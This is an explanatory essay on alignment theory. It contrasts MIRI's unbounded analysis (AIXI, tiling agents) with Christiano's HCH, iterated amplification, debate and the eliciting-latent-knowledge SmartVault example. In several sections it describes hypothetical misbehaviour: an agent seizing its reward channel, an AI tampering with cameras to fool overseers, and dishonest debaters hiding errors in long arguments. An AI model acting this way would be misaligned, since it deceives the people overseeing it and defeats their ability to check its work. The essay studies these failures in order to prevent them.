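# Paul Christiano's idealized procedures (HCH, amplification and worst-case analysis) compared with MIRI's unbounded analysis

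## How MIRI reasons from unlimited computing power

An AI system is aligned if it is trying to do what its operators want. Many alignment researchers are concerned with systems far more capable than today's. Because these systems do not exist yet, researchers cannot run experiments on them. They can instead test current models and extrapolate, or reason from an idealization, a deliberately unrealistic assumption that makes a problem simple enough to think through, as physicists do when they leave out friction.

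Two lines of research have relied heavily on idealizations. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000, studied programs with unlimited computing power. Paul Christiano studied an endless tree of people who consult copies of themselves, and later a method of testing proposals against the worst plausible case. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) describes him as a former leader of alignment work at OpenAI and former head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute. He now heads the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical alignment research.

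Christiano wanted his idealizations to lead to competitive methods. A method is competitive if the aligned system needs little more computation than the unaligned system it would replace and is nearly as capable. MIRI's researchers set competitiveness aside at first because they doubted that anyone could yet describe a solution, even one that used unlimited computing power.

### The chess example

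Yudkowsky explains MIRI's approach in an undated essay, *Unbounded analysis*. The term means working out what a program would do if computing power were unlimited. Some of these programs would need a computer larger than physics allows. Others would need hypercomputation, a hypothetical kind of computing that no ordinary computer could do, however large. A problem has an "unbounded solution" if someone can write a program that would solve it with unlimited computing power, and a "bounded solution" if the program also works on a real computer.

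Yudkowsky's main example is chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe published an essay on the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing automaton. Poe argued correctly that a person must be hiding inside, but he also argued, wrongly, that no machine could play chess. He reasoned that each step in arithmetic follows necessarily from the one before, so gears can carry it out, as in Charles Babbage's calculating machine. In chess, he thought, no move follows necessarily from the position, and the opponent's free choice interrupts whatever sequence the machine has begun. Yudkowsky admires this argument because Poe had noticed that chess is hard to compute because the number of possible moves grows so quickly.

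Claude Shannon's 1950 paper, which Yudkowsky calls the first on computer chess, contained the missing idea. A program can follow every legal move, every reply to it and so on to the end of every possible game. It marks each final position as a win, a loss or a draw, then works backward, assuming both players always choose their best move. The search is finite because a game is a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. No real computer could finish it, so Shannon also described weaker programs that look only a limited number of moves ahead and judge a position by counting pieces. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, after several further insights. One was alpha-beta pruning, which skips lines of play that cannot affect the choice of move.

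Yudkowsky argues from this history that anyone who cannot solve a problem with infinite computing power cannot solve it with a finite amount, because a program that runs on a small computer would also run on an infinite one. He says that a person who cannot state even a solution that uses infinite computing power is "in some sense confused" about what work the program has to do. Having such a solution does not guarantee a practical one, since 47 years passed between Shannon's solution in principle and a program that could beat the chess champion.

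The first half of this is plain logic. The diagnosis of confusion is less secure, because people can obtain a working program without understanding it, for example by training a neural network. Yudkowsky would probably answer with his remark that it would not have helped Poe to see Deep Blue's code without Shannon's outline. Poe would have had a working chess program without knowing why it worked. Much of the disagreement between MIRI and its critics is about whether that kind of ignorance is tolerable when an AI system is more capable than its makers.

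About a decade ago, when Yudkowsky was writing, nobody knew how to write a program that would be a "nice AI" if it ran on an impossibly large computer. He took this as a sign of missing concepts, and proposed separating out pieces of the alignment problem and looking for an unbounded solution to each. The proposal is attractive only to someone who agrees that concepts are missing. Nobody needs an unbounded analysis of a driverless car, since engineers already have driverless cars that work. A researcher who thinks that current methods need only a few adjustments to produce an aligned system has little reason to start by assuming unlimited computing power.

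Another of Yudkowsky's reasons for working this way is that as agents grow more capable, their behavior may depend less on the quirks of a particular algorithm. Early chess programs seemed to play oddly, in ways that reflected how they worked, while modern ones just seem to make good moves, so a theory of ideal play describes modern programs better. He also thought the AI algorithms of the time were too limited to display some of the behavior that worried him, such as an agent reasoning about changes to its own code.

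### AIXI and the agent outside the world

Yudkowsky distinguishes unlimited computing power from "unrealism", his term for other ways a model can depart from reality. An unrealistic agent may know its environment perfectly or be able to simulate all of it. The environment may pause each turn until the agent finishes computing. The agent may also be "Cartesian", meaning that a perfect barrier separates it from the world and lets through only sensory data and motor commands. A model can be unbounded without being unrealistic, or the reverse. Deep Blue was bounded because it ran on real hardware, but its setting was unrealistic, with fixed rules and an opponent who waited for each move. Results from an unrealistic setup may not carry over to real systems, while mistakes in an unbounded program are easier to miss because it can never be run.

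AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, is both unbounded and Cartesian. It receives observations and a numerical reward, and it acts in turns:

1. It considers every computer program that could have produced its observations so far, given the actions it has taken.
2. It gives each program a weight that shrinks with length, 2^−ℓ for a program of ℓ bits, so that simpler explanations count for more.
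3. It uses these weighted programs to predict the total reward from each possible plan, and takes the first action of the best one.

Yudkowsky calls AIXI a watershed for alignment theory because it was the first complete specification of an unbounded agent, and so the first design whose misalignment anyone could identify exactly. AIXI receives its reward as a number through an input channel. If it finds a plan that takes control of whatever sets that number, the plan will usually score higher than one that earns the reward as the designers intended. Nobody could answer this criticism by saying they had meant something else, because every part of the definition was already fixed. The argument applies to an agent that maximizes a reward signal by explicit planning, but it does not establish whether a system trained with rewards will become such an agent.

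AIXI's specification stops making sense once the agent is part of the world. Every program on AIXI's list takes actions as input and returns observations and rewards. These programs are all computable and AIXI is not, so none of them can contain AIXI. It therefore cannot represent an action that changes how it will choose its next one. Yudkowsky's examples are an agent that can take drugs and an agent that can drop an anvil on its own head. AIXI could predict what its sensors would report as the anvil fell, but it would keep planning later moves as though it would still be there to make them. AIXI also needs unlimited computing power while its environment has only a limited amount, which is impossible if the environment includes AIXI. When Yudkowsky wrote, nobody had an unbounded solution for an agent inside its world.

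He uses the same case to show how a theorist can appear to solve a problem by naming it. Someone might say that the agent adds up the expected reward from its actions in the ordinary way, plus a residual term for the value of any effects on its own hardware and thinking. But no one has said how to calculate that term, so nobody could turn the formula into a program, even for a computer with unlimited computing power, and the problem remains unsolved.

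### Tiling agents

The tiling-agents problem concerns an agent that builds a successor. Yudkowsky asks for the simplest nontrivial case in which an agent's current reasoning leads it to want to create another agent with similar properties and the same goals. The successor should be willing to do the same, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. He compares the exercise to working out how a cannonball could circle a perfectly spherical Earth with no atmosphere. Anyone who understands orbits can explain the cannonball, even though nobody would fly to the Moon that way.

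With unlimited computing power, the first agent can simulate the second exactly, see everything it would ever do, work out the consequences and approve the design if they are acceptable to it. Yudkowsky rejects this solution because an agent that can foresee every action never has to use generalizations, abstractions or probabilities, and the puzzle was how to judge a mind without foreseeing its every action. The first agent must also be larger than its successor to simulate it exactly. Each generation would therefore have to be smaller than the last, which makes the solution useless as a model of AI systems that improve themselves.

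So he also requires that the agent be able to approve a successor without knowing exactly what the successor will do. He derives this requirement from what he calls Vinge's Principle, after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. People can already do something like this. For example, a person can have good reason to trust a chess program that plays far better than they do, even though they can't predict its moves.

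The next model has deterministic agents in an environment with known rules. The first agent searches without limit for a proof, in first-order logic, that building its successor will have good results. The model is still extremely unrealistic, but the problem is no longer too easy. One obstacle is Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic. To rely on its successor's proofs, the agent has to accept that whatever the successor proves is true. If both use the same formal system, Löb's theorem implies that the system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" only for statements it can already prove. The agent therefore cannot trust its successor's proofs in general. The obvious remedy is to build a successor that reasons in a weaker system, but then each generation is weaker than the last.

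Yudkowsky concedes that the problem may come from the use of logic and might disappear for agents that reason with probabilities, but he says that someone should then show how. This is a fair challenge to anyone who claims that the problem is easy. It gives less reason to think that real AI systems will run into the problem, since a theorist can always produce hard puzzles by choosing a restrictive setting.

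The exact-simulation answer illustrates the failure he discusses at most length, simplifying away the confusing part of the problem. He thinks the main warning sign is that the paper was too easy to write. His remedy, which he follows with tiling agents, is to say exactly what the simplification removed and make that a requirement for the next attempt.

### Doing without running code

Nobody can run the programs used in unbounded analysis, so some conceptual and empirical errors go uncaught. Yudkowsky calls this the "classic pitfall" of the method, and his answer covers mostly the conceptual errors. He imagines a philosopher who holds that a chess program should choose the move with the greatest "ideal goodness" and writes this quantity as a symbol in a formal-looking paper. When the philosopher tries to write the program, the code that displays the board and accepts moves is manageable,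 with random numbers standing in for goodness, but the philosopher has nothing to write for the part that calculates goodness. Yudkowsky points out that the philosopher discovered the problem by being unable to finish the program, before running anything, and could have discovered it sooner by trying to outline the code on a whiteboard.

Yudkowsky allows that building things can help. If Poe had tried to make a machine that could tell legal chess moves from illegal ones, he might have discovered the idea of search. But Yudkowsky thinks Shannon succeeded where Poe failed mainly because Alonzo Church, Alan Turing and others had worked out in the meantime what computation is. Work on tiling agents remained theoretical for roughly nine years, and the best partial solution he knew of was worked out on whiteboards.

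Working through an idea on a whiteboard will reveal any term that nobody can define. It helps much less when a model is well defined but wrong about how real systems behave, and Yudkowsky has no comparable substitute for experiments to catch that kind of error.

### MIRI's change of direction

MIRI calls its research on idealized models of reasoning agents "agent foundations", and this was a main focus from 2013. Its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* describes a turn in 2017 to more engineering-heavy alignment research, which Nate Soares, one of MIRI's leaders, judged in December 2020 to have "largely failed". The Agent Foundations team stayed the same size through 2021 and 2022, though MIRI did not try to expand it. By the start of 2024, MIRI expected to rank policy and public communication above any research. Yudkowsky and Soares had come to think that humanity should enhance its intelligence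 before attempting technical alignment. Not everyone at MIRI agreed, and a dissenting note in the same update argues that research is MIRI's greater comparative advantage in the medium to long term.

The Agent Foundations team left at the end of June 2024. MIRI explained in its newsletter that AI capabilities had advanced quickly and that Soares and Yudkowsky had grown increasingly pessimistic about "this type of work yielding significant results within the relevant timeframes". Abram Demski, a member of the team, wrote more bluntly in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that MIRI had "eliminated" it. That December, MIRI (2024) wrote that alignment research, including its own, had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster". A year later, MIRI (2025) said it had a communications team and a governance team, both working to stop the race to superintelligence, and did "a small amount" of in-house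 alignment research. It has the money to continue this work. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports gifts of $10 million and $2.9 million on top of the $3.4 million from the fundraiser.

These statements are mainly about time. None of them retracts the argument from chess, but that argument allows for a 47-year gap between a solution in principle and a usable one, which is little help to people who expect superintelligence soon. The statements also suggest that the program moved too slowly, since by MIRI's own account the field, including MIRI, had made little progress relative to what was needed. In a discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, an employee speaking personally was more favorable about the team itself, calling it "a slam dunk at the time" and saying that many of its ideas had become basic to how people discuss agency in AI.

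The research now continues at Resolution, a nonprofit that members of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team and of Timaeus, an alignment theory group, launched in June 2026 under the name Sequent (Clark 2026, *Import AI 461*). In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen announced that he would work there with Demski, Sam Eisenstat, Scott Garrabrant and Kaarel Hänni "in the spirit of" the MIRI team. Their first projects concern how minds form concepts, trust between agents, and the foundations of game theory. They also hope to use AI to speed up the work, though Gillen is unsure how much it will help. He thinks the research is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon, and he ranks efforts to delay superintelligence above most technical safety work, including his own.

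## An endless tree of people: HCH and iterated amplification

MIRI's idealized agents are single programs with unlimited computing power, whereas Christiano's first well-known idealization consists of an unlimited number of people with ordinary abilities. *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), first posted in January 2016, describes a man named Hugh who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers each question exactly as Hugh would if he could consult the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end.

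Christiano calls this process HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH", after Yudkowsky suggested a recursive acronym. Christiano thought it was the best available way to precisely specify "a human's enlightened judgment", roughly what a person would conclude with far more time to think. An AI system that gave the same answers as HCH could be far more capable than any one person, while a person would still have chosen every step behind those answers.

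### The definition and its fixed points

HCH is easier to work with if the tree has a limited number of levels. Let H(Q, M) be the answer a person H gives to question Q when they can consult a machine M. Then:

- HCH₀(Q) is the person's unaided answer to Q.
- HCHₙ₊₁(Q) = H(Q, HCHₙ), the person's answer when they can consult HCHₙ.

The imitation is perfect, the supply of copies is unlimited, and time stops for each person while their helpers work. But each person still has ordinary abilities and a fixed amount of time, perhaps an hour. Whether a tree of such people could solve very hard problems depends on whether hard thinking can be split into pieces small enough for one person to handle in that time. The claim that it can is known as the factored cognition hypothesis.

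One commenter on the post asked Christiano to imagine ten levels, with each person thinking for a day and asking ten questions of the level below. That comes to about 1.1 billion days of work, or three million years. Christiano guessed that such a tree could roughly "go from no calculus to general relativity", at least if its members could also pass around references to long documents, though he said most people were less optimistic. The commenter replied that one day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus and asked what people at each level would be doing, but nobody in the thread answered.

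The original definition has no level zero. It allows any fixed point, meaning any machine M for which M(Q) = H(Q, M) for every question Q. The same commenter pointed out that there may be many fixed points. For example, a machine that gives a "universal answer" that brainwashes its user into repeating it would satisfy the definition. Christiano agreed that when chains of questions can go on forever, specifying the person does not specify a unique HCH. He thought anyone who finds a bad solution needs to work to rule it out, and shouldn't expect a training method to find the right one by luck.

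Starting from level zero removes the ambiguity, because a brainwashing answer can then appear only if someone in the tree comes up with it. Starting there doesn't guarantee useful answers, though. Someone who forwards every question to the machine unchanged gets their own unaided answer back, however many levels there are. Someone who always contradicts the machine on yes-or-no questions gets answers that alternate as n increases. HCH works as intended when people break each hard question into easier ones and every chain ends in a question that someone can answer alone. The answer then stops changing once n reaches the length of the longest chain.

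### Versions that a computer could run

Christiano also defined versions of HCH that start from an existing technology. HCHᴾ is what a prediction algorithm P predicts a person would say after consulting HCHᴾ. In max-HCHᴬ, a reinforcement learning algorithm A looks for the output that a person would rate most highly after consulting max-HCHᴬ. Another version uses a prediction market.

HCHᴾ differs from P's prediction of HCH, which would require P to estimate the output of an endless tree that nobody has observed. In HCHᴾ, P only has to predict one person consulting a system that exists, so researchers can collect examples to train P on. Christiano expected HCHᴾ to make worse predictions in general but to be easier to build.

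None of these versions can be more capable than the predictor, learner or market inside it. Christiano's intuition was that max-HCHᴬ could probably match the underlying algorithm and that the other two probably couldn't. He also thought that a person who is more guarded about the machine's output is more likely to keep the system working in their interests, but makes it less capable.

### HCH as a model of computation

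Another way to study HCH is to ask which problems it could solve if everyone in it followed the best possible strategy. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) used this approach for a related proposal in which two AI systems argue and a person picks the winner. Evan Hubinger (2020) extended it to HCH in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*. He models the person as an algorithm that can solve any problem in P, the class of problems a computer can solve in time that grows polynomially with the length of the question. A proposal "accesses" a larger class if the person has a polynomial-time strategy that leads an optimal model to answer every problem in that class correctly.

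The answer depends on what people in the tree can send each other. In weak HCH they exchange ordinary text, and nobody can read or write more than a polynomial amount. In strong HCH, messages can also contain pointers, which are short labels that stand for pieces of text. *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, from Ought, a research organization that studied how to break down tasks, gives the example of sorting a million items. Without pointers, nobody could even give the list to the first person. With them, a person can pass on an item labeled "#1" without reading it, or open it to read it. Ought also credits strong HCH with the idea of pointers to people, which let someone ask an earlier helper a follow-up question.

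| What the model imitates | Largest class proved so far | Problems in that class |
|---|---|---|
| An unaided person | P | Solvable in polynomial time |
| Weak HCH | EXP | Solvable in exponential time |
| Strong HCH | R | Solvable by some program that always finishes, however long it takes |

Hubinger proved that weak HCH accesses PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. In the proof, each person receives the entire contents of a computer's memory, carries out one step of the program and passes on the result. Six days later, Hubinger's *Weak HCH accesses EXP* (2020) improved the result. A program that runs for exponential time may fill more memory than anyone can read, so each person answers a question about a single memory cell at a single moment. The answer depends only on a few facts about the moment before. The numbers that identify the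 cell and the moment may be exponentially large, but a person can write them in a polynomial number of digits. With pointers, the size of the memory no longer matters, and strong HCH reaches R.

All of these results are lower bounds, and they assume a model that has learned its task perfectly. A commenter on Hubinger's first post objected that nobody can build machines that solve problems outside P, so safety arguments about perfect models may not apply to the models people train. Another commenter took the classes as an analogy, because they describe how difficulty grows with size, whereas people have fixed limits. He could solve small cases of a problem that most theorists believe is outside P, but he couldn't multiply a trillion numbers, which is inside it. On that reading, the results are useful for comparing designs and showing how much pointers add, but they are a poor guide to what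 a real system could do.

### Iterated amplification

Iterated amplification is Christiano's method for training a model to approximate HCH. In the amplification step, a person H answers harder questions by handing sub-questions to many copies of the current model, Aₙ. In the distillation step, developers train a faster model to reproduce the answers of the whole team:

Aₙ₊₁ = Distill(Amplify(H, Aₙ))

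Beth Barnes, who worked on these methods with Christiano, explained the process on the podcast AXRP (2021). The first model imitates a person doing small tasks. The next imitates a person who can give parts of a problem to the first model, so it imitates a two-level tree. After enough rounds, a single model should be equivalent to a large HCH tree. If A₀ imitated the unaided person perfectly and every later distillation were perfect, Aₙ would be the same as HCHₙ.

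For example, suppose that people need to add 64 numbers. A person whose list has one number reports it. A person with a longer list splits it in half, gives each half to a different helper, and adds the two totals they return. The full tree has 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 64 = 127 nodes. In training, A₀ handles lists of one number, A₁ handles lists of two, and A₂ handles lists of four. After six rounds, A₆ can add 64 numbers by itself, even though no person has had to add more than two numbers at a time.

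Small errors build up quickly in a tree like this. If each node errs independently 1% of the time, the probability that all 127 nodes are correct is 0.99^127, or about 28%. *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, lists "reliability amplification" as part of the plan, which means combining several unreliable answers into a more reliable one. If three independent copies handled each node and took a majority vote, the error rate per node would fall to about 0.03%, and the tree would be free of errors about 96% of the time. But copies of the same model are likely to make the same mistakes, and voting doesn't help with those.

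Amplification also has to preserve alignment, but a team of well-meaning agents can still do the wrong thing. In an example from the FAQ, one group of agents is trying to increase YouTube's revenue and decides that the site needs more views. A second group, which doesn't know what the views are for, raises the number by counting each view three times. Christiano's plan left open how to prevent this sort of failure. Yudkowsky published a critique of the approach in 2018.

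The FAQ also explains that distillation involves more than imitation, contrary to a common impression. The new model also receives rewards for actions the amplified team approves of, and it has to explain its reasoning. Because the team is more capable than the model it is training, it should be able to recognize a deceptive plan. Thorough checks take a lot of work, so the team audits a random sample of the model's work and penalizes deception severely. This works only if the team can understand the reasoning of a more complex model, which the FAQ calls a major open problem.

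### The 2018 experiment

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, tested the training process on five toy problems:

- applying a permutation of 64 items up to 64 times
- working out the value of a variable from a chain of 64 assignments
- adding up the values of a function over all inputs that match a pattern
- finding the distance between two points in a network
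- finding which tree in a forest contains a given point

A hand-written algorithm, H, took the place of the person. To apply a permutation 2k times, for instance, it asked for the result of applying it k times, then asked for the result of applying it k more times to that. Four processes ran in parallel:

1. H answered some questions with help from the current model, X, and the researchers recorded its sub-questions and final answers.
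2. A second model learned to imitate H.
3. This imitator answered many more questions with help from X.
4. X learned to predict the resulting answers.

X began by answering at random. It first learned to answer the questions that H could answer without help, which let it help H with slightly harder ones, and so on. The researchers compared amplification with training a model directly on correct answers. Amplification solved all five tasks with at worst a modest slowdown, and used about twice as much computation per question. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to H per task, whereas direct training needed tens of millions of examples. On the permutation task, accuracy was slightly lower at each deeper level, because an answer depended on several correct answers from the level below.

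So the process can be stable even though the model learns from a target that its own answers help produce. This was not obvious in advance. But Christiano and colleagues chose problems that they already knew how to break down, and wrote that the experiments therefore "don't shed any light" on whether people can break down interesting real tasks. In OpenAI's announcement, Christiano and Amodei called the work preliminary and said later versions would probably include feedback from real people.

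They argue for decomposition in real tasks by analogy with organizations. Teams often outperform individuals despite office politics and conflicting incentives, which copies of a model would not have. To judge a design for a transit system, one copy could estimate the costs, another could look at who the routes serve, and a person could weigh the results. The division of labor doesn't have to be efficient, because the next model can learn from ten copies that together do only 10% better than one. This is plausible for a single round, but HCH works only if the gains continue through many rounds and people who see only a small part of a problem keep making sensible choices.

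AI systems have since become very good at mathematics and programming, but that is weak evidence about decomposition. Developers trained them largely on problems whose answers a program can check, and amplification was supposed to work without that kind of training signal. The training also doesn't require the model to reason in steps that a person could carry out separately.

### Inaccessible information

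A trained model may know things that nobody could reach by reasoning, even if people can break down any problem they could reason through. Christiano (2021), in *My research methodology*, describes a model that learns to predict video by searching through a huge number of possible theories of the physical world until it finds one that works well. The theory also covers things that no camera shows, such as what code is running on a computer. Christiano calls knowledge like this "inaccessible information" if people can neither check it themselves nor count on training to make the model report it.

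In principle, an HCH tree could learn from the same videos. One person could ask a helper to summarize the evidence in the first half of the data, ask another to summarize the second half, and combine the results, much as in the addition example. But the summaries that would justify the final theory are too large for the model to memorize, and rebuilding them for every question would take too much computation. The model ends up with conclusions that the tree can't feasibly reproduce.

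This leaves the developers with two bad options. They can refuse to use the theory, but then their system is less capable than an unaligned one that uses it, so the method isn't competitive. Or they can use it to choose plans without being able to learn from it what is happening off camera. The plan that looks best might then be one in which a distant computer takes over the cameras and shows people pleasant but false images.

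The argument assumes that a model's most valuable knowledge will come from a search too big to repeat in pieces, which Christiano offered as a plausible case rather than a prediction. It does not require the model to be hostile or the people to be careless.

### Obfuscated arguments

Experiments with people turned up another problem. To test AI debate, Barnes, Christiano and their collaborators had people debate physics questions in front of human judges. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* reports fixes for several ways of cheating, such as evasiveness and ambiguous language, but none for "obfuscated arguments". A dishonest debater can often construct such an argument, which is long and contains a fatal error that neither side can find.

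Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a very large number known not to be prime but too hard to factor. A dishonest debater who wants to show that it is prime picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor smaller than X and none larger than X. The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false, but can't say which without learning something about the factors. Splitting each claim into smaller ranges produces more claims, almost all of them true. Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would fool anyone for long, because a judge could learn to distrust it. But for every physics question they studied, they could build dishonest arguments that were much harder to tell from honest ones.

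Their recipe is to choose a sub-claim that sounds relevant and has about a 50% chance of being true if the overall answer is false, argue for it, and repeat. After many rounds, the dishonest debater has either arrived at a true claim or collected enough false ones to support almost any conclusion. Honest arguments can also be long and fragile. They worked out less than half of each of two honest examples, and each tree already had about 30 nodes. The largest disagreement at the end of any branch was between roughly 100% and 96% confidence. Judges would often have needed to be at least 99% sure of a step to side with the honest debater, which is probably more than they can manage.

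Barnes and Christiano believe this may be an important limitation of amplification as well as debate. Both methods rely on checking a small part of a huge tree and trusting the rest. If an argument has a million steps and one is wrong, checking a thousand at random will find the error only 0.1% of the time. The earlier results on complexity classes avoid the problem by assuming debaters with unlimited computing power, who can always find the flaw.

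Prover-estimator debate, a protocol from 2025, tries to remove the dishonest side's advantage. A prover breaks a claim into steps, and an estimator gives a probability that each step is true. The prover must then pick a step where the estimate is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. A dishonest prover who doesn't know where the flaw is will struggle to do this, and the estimator never has to find the flaw. In theory, an honest debater can win with about as much computing power as the opponent. The guarantee holds only if the argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the steps' probabilities don't change its conclusion. It's unclear how many important arguments meet this condition. The honest physics arguments might not, because a few percentage points of doubt about one step could matter.

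### Christiano's loss of confidence

In a discussion under *My research methodology*, Christiano described how his views had changed. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, had asked why inaccessible information led him to look for a new algorithm when people had raised similar objections years earlier. One early objection was that people who each know only one language could not translate between two by splitting up the work. A model can learn how to translate by training on a large amount of text, but it is hard to see how those people could reproduce that knowledge by asking each other questions.

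Christiano replied that he remembered discussing the translation example at a workshop, probably in 2016. At the time, he thought learning from data might take place inside the tree, and that the main difficulty would be keeping that learning aligned. Until mid-2017 he considered it plausible that something like iterated amplification would work without too many big changes. By early 2018 he thought it needed "more fundamental extra ingredients". He said his views changed slowly in between in large part because he had moved to more applied work in 2016. He also said he had probably always been able to think of a way for amplification to fail, and that it had taken him a while to work out what a safe system would need to do in the worst case.

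In 2020 he still considered amplification the best concrete alignment strategy to scale up, though he doubted that either amplification or debate would be enough alone. His next proposal, imitative generalization, was meant to capture the knowledge that amplification could not reach. It searches for a theory of the data that people could understand with help from AI assistants.

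## Searching for the worst case: the 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge

By 2021, Christiano was judging alignment proposals by whether he could imagine a way for them to fail. In *My research methodology*, he calls an AI system "egregiously misaligned" if it strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. Most methods for preventing this depend on how neural networks behave, for example on how they generalize from training to new situations. Christiano wanted a method that would work however the networks turn out to behave. His goal was a competitive training algorithm for which nobody can tell a plausible story that ends in egregious misalignment.

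In practice, Christiano alternates between thinking of an algorithm and thinking of a story in which it fails. One story is enough to reject an algorithm, even if the story is unlikely, as long as it doesn't contradict anything he knows about the world. He also rejects an algorithm if he can tell a story in which it is uncompetitive.

This is a higher standard than working in the typical case, but Christiano thought it might be easier to meet. It is often quicker to think of one way an algorithm could fail than to work out how it would behave in practice. Researchers can spend much of their time on very simple cases, because the algorithm has to work in those too. They also don't need to predict what future AI will look like if they have considered a wide range of possibilities. One commenter worried that a solution to a toy case might not work on anything real. Christiano replied that researchers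 were still a long way from an algorithm that handles all the toy cases.

Christiano put the chance of finding an algorithm that passes this test at 25 to 50%. He was optimistic partly because he thought people in mathematics and theoretical computer science surprisingly often either solve a problem or learn clearly why they can't. If the search failed, he expected to find a "hard case", a simple situation in which egregious misalignment seems inevitable. He called this a great consolation prize, since it would show what causes the misalignment. Even if the search succeeded, he did not expect a proof of safety. He also thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights were coming and only empirical work would matter.

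### The SmartVault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) applies this method to a single problem. Its example is an imaginary building, the SmartVault, that protects a diamond. The building's sensors and machinery are too complicated for people to operate, so the owners train an AI system to operate them. The system's predictor takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show next. The system searches for a sequence of actions whose forecast video would look good to people, then carries it out.

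Some action sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One might replace the diamond with a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing the diamond after a thief has taken it. The video would look fine, but the predictor can forecast it reliably only if its calculations somehow reflect the tampering. Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, means getting a model to report facts that its calculations reflect but its sensors do not show. Extra cameras might help for a while, but Christiano and his coauthors did not want safety to depend on adding sensors faster than an AI system finds ways to fool them.

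They start by adding a second output to the predictor, called the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions about what is going on. To make the problem definite, they suppose that people and the predictor both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables with arrows showing which depend on which. A reasoner who knows the values of some variables can use it to calculate the probabilities of the others. The two nets can have different variables. The predictor's might have variables for what is at every point in space, while a person's has a single variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" and "inside a robber's pack".

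Training could produce either of two reporters. The direct translator converts the predictor's variables into the person's variables and answers from those. The human simulator takes only the actions and the forecast video, works out what a person who saw them would believe, and gives that as its answer. Asked whether the diamond is still in the room, they would answer as follows:

| What happens | Can people label it? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
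|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays put and the camera works | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in full view | Yes | No | No |
| A thief takes the diamond after secretly tampering with the camera | No | No | Yes |

The training data contain only cases like the first two, because people cannot give reliable answers in the third. Both reporters answer all of these correctly, so they have the same loss (the measure of error that training tries to reduce). If people label a case wrongly, the human simulator gets a lower loss, because it repeats their mistake. The problem remains even if people make no mistakes, as Christiano and his coauthors assume. If training happens to produce the human simulator, the system will still choose plans that fool people.

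### Four rounds of builder and breaker

Christiano and colleagues present their research as a game. A builder proposes a training strategy, and a breaker describes a situation in which it could produce a bad reporter. The builder can ask for more detail and try to show that the situation is inconsistent. If the builder can't show this, it needs another strategy. The breaker has to describe a clear failure, in which the model understands the question and gives an unambiguously wrong answer even though it knows the answer is wrong.

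The builder's first strategy is to train the reporter on easy questions and hope that it answers hard ones honestly. This seems plausible at first because the predictor has already inferred what is happening, so translating its conclusions may be the most natural way for the reporter to answer. The breaker's counterexample is the human simulator.

Next, the builder asks a trusted person to operate the SmartVault, try to fool other people, and then label the data. Suppose the camera software has 100 weaknesses that a person could find. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9. An observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90 and concludes that nothing is wrong. A reporter that imitates the observer now gets the answer wrong, which gives the direct translator an advantage. But the breaker can describe a reporter that still uses only human concepts but applies them more thoroughly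 than any person would, checking all 100 weaknesses. This reporter misses the operator's trick only when the predictor misses it too, and then the direct translator is also wrong. If the AI system later corrupted the camera's memory using a fact about transistors that no person knows, the thorough reporter would say that all was well.

So the builder tries to improve what people know. AI assistants, trained by amplification, debate or something similar, help people do science until they understand the world as well as the predictor does. Christiano and his coauthors assume that these assistants are honest and work as well as anyone could hope. The breaker replies that gradient descent, the standard way of training a neural network through many small adjustments, may be a more efficient way to acquire knowledge than science. For example, training a model to predict how proteins fold might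 take far fewer resources than training one that can also explain why they fold that way.

This counterexample depends on limited computing power. Suppose that training the unaligned SmartVault takes an amount of computation C, and that AI-assisted science would need 100C to reach the same knowledge. A competitive method can use only a little more than C, so people would still have gaps in their understanding, and a reporter limited to the best human-understandable theory would pass every test they could set. With 100C, they could match the predictor's knowledge and label the difficult cases correctly. An analysis that allowed unlimited computing power, as MIRI's did, would therefore not reveal this failure. The builder could also win by showing that groups of people can learn anything gradient descent can with a similar amount of computation, but Christiano and his coauthors did not see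 how to show this.

The fourth strategy, imitative generalization, uses machine learning to search for the knowledge people lack:

1. Consider possible changes to a person's Bayes net.
2. Train a model to predict what forecasts the person, with AI help, would make after adopting each change.
3. Search for the change that gives the best forecasts, with a penalty for changes that people find improbable.

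The builder hopes the result will add facts about transistors while keeping familiar concepts such as "diamond" and "robber". The breaker answers that the best net for forecasting might not contain those concepts. People could then use it to predict the video, but they would not know how to learn about the diamond from it. Christiano and his coauthors call the problem of matching people's concepts to the net's "ontology identification".

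Christiano had told a more exotic version of this story in *My research methodology*. In it, a model describes the world atom by atom and makes its forecasts directly from that description. Adding statements about how atoms make up people or diamonds would complicate the theory without improving its forecasts, so the search leaves them out. Christiano then realized that the story was impossible, because a computer cannot simulate every atom of a world that contains it. But he kept the counterexample, because the same problem arose when he replaced the atoms with a simpler description that was still alien to people.

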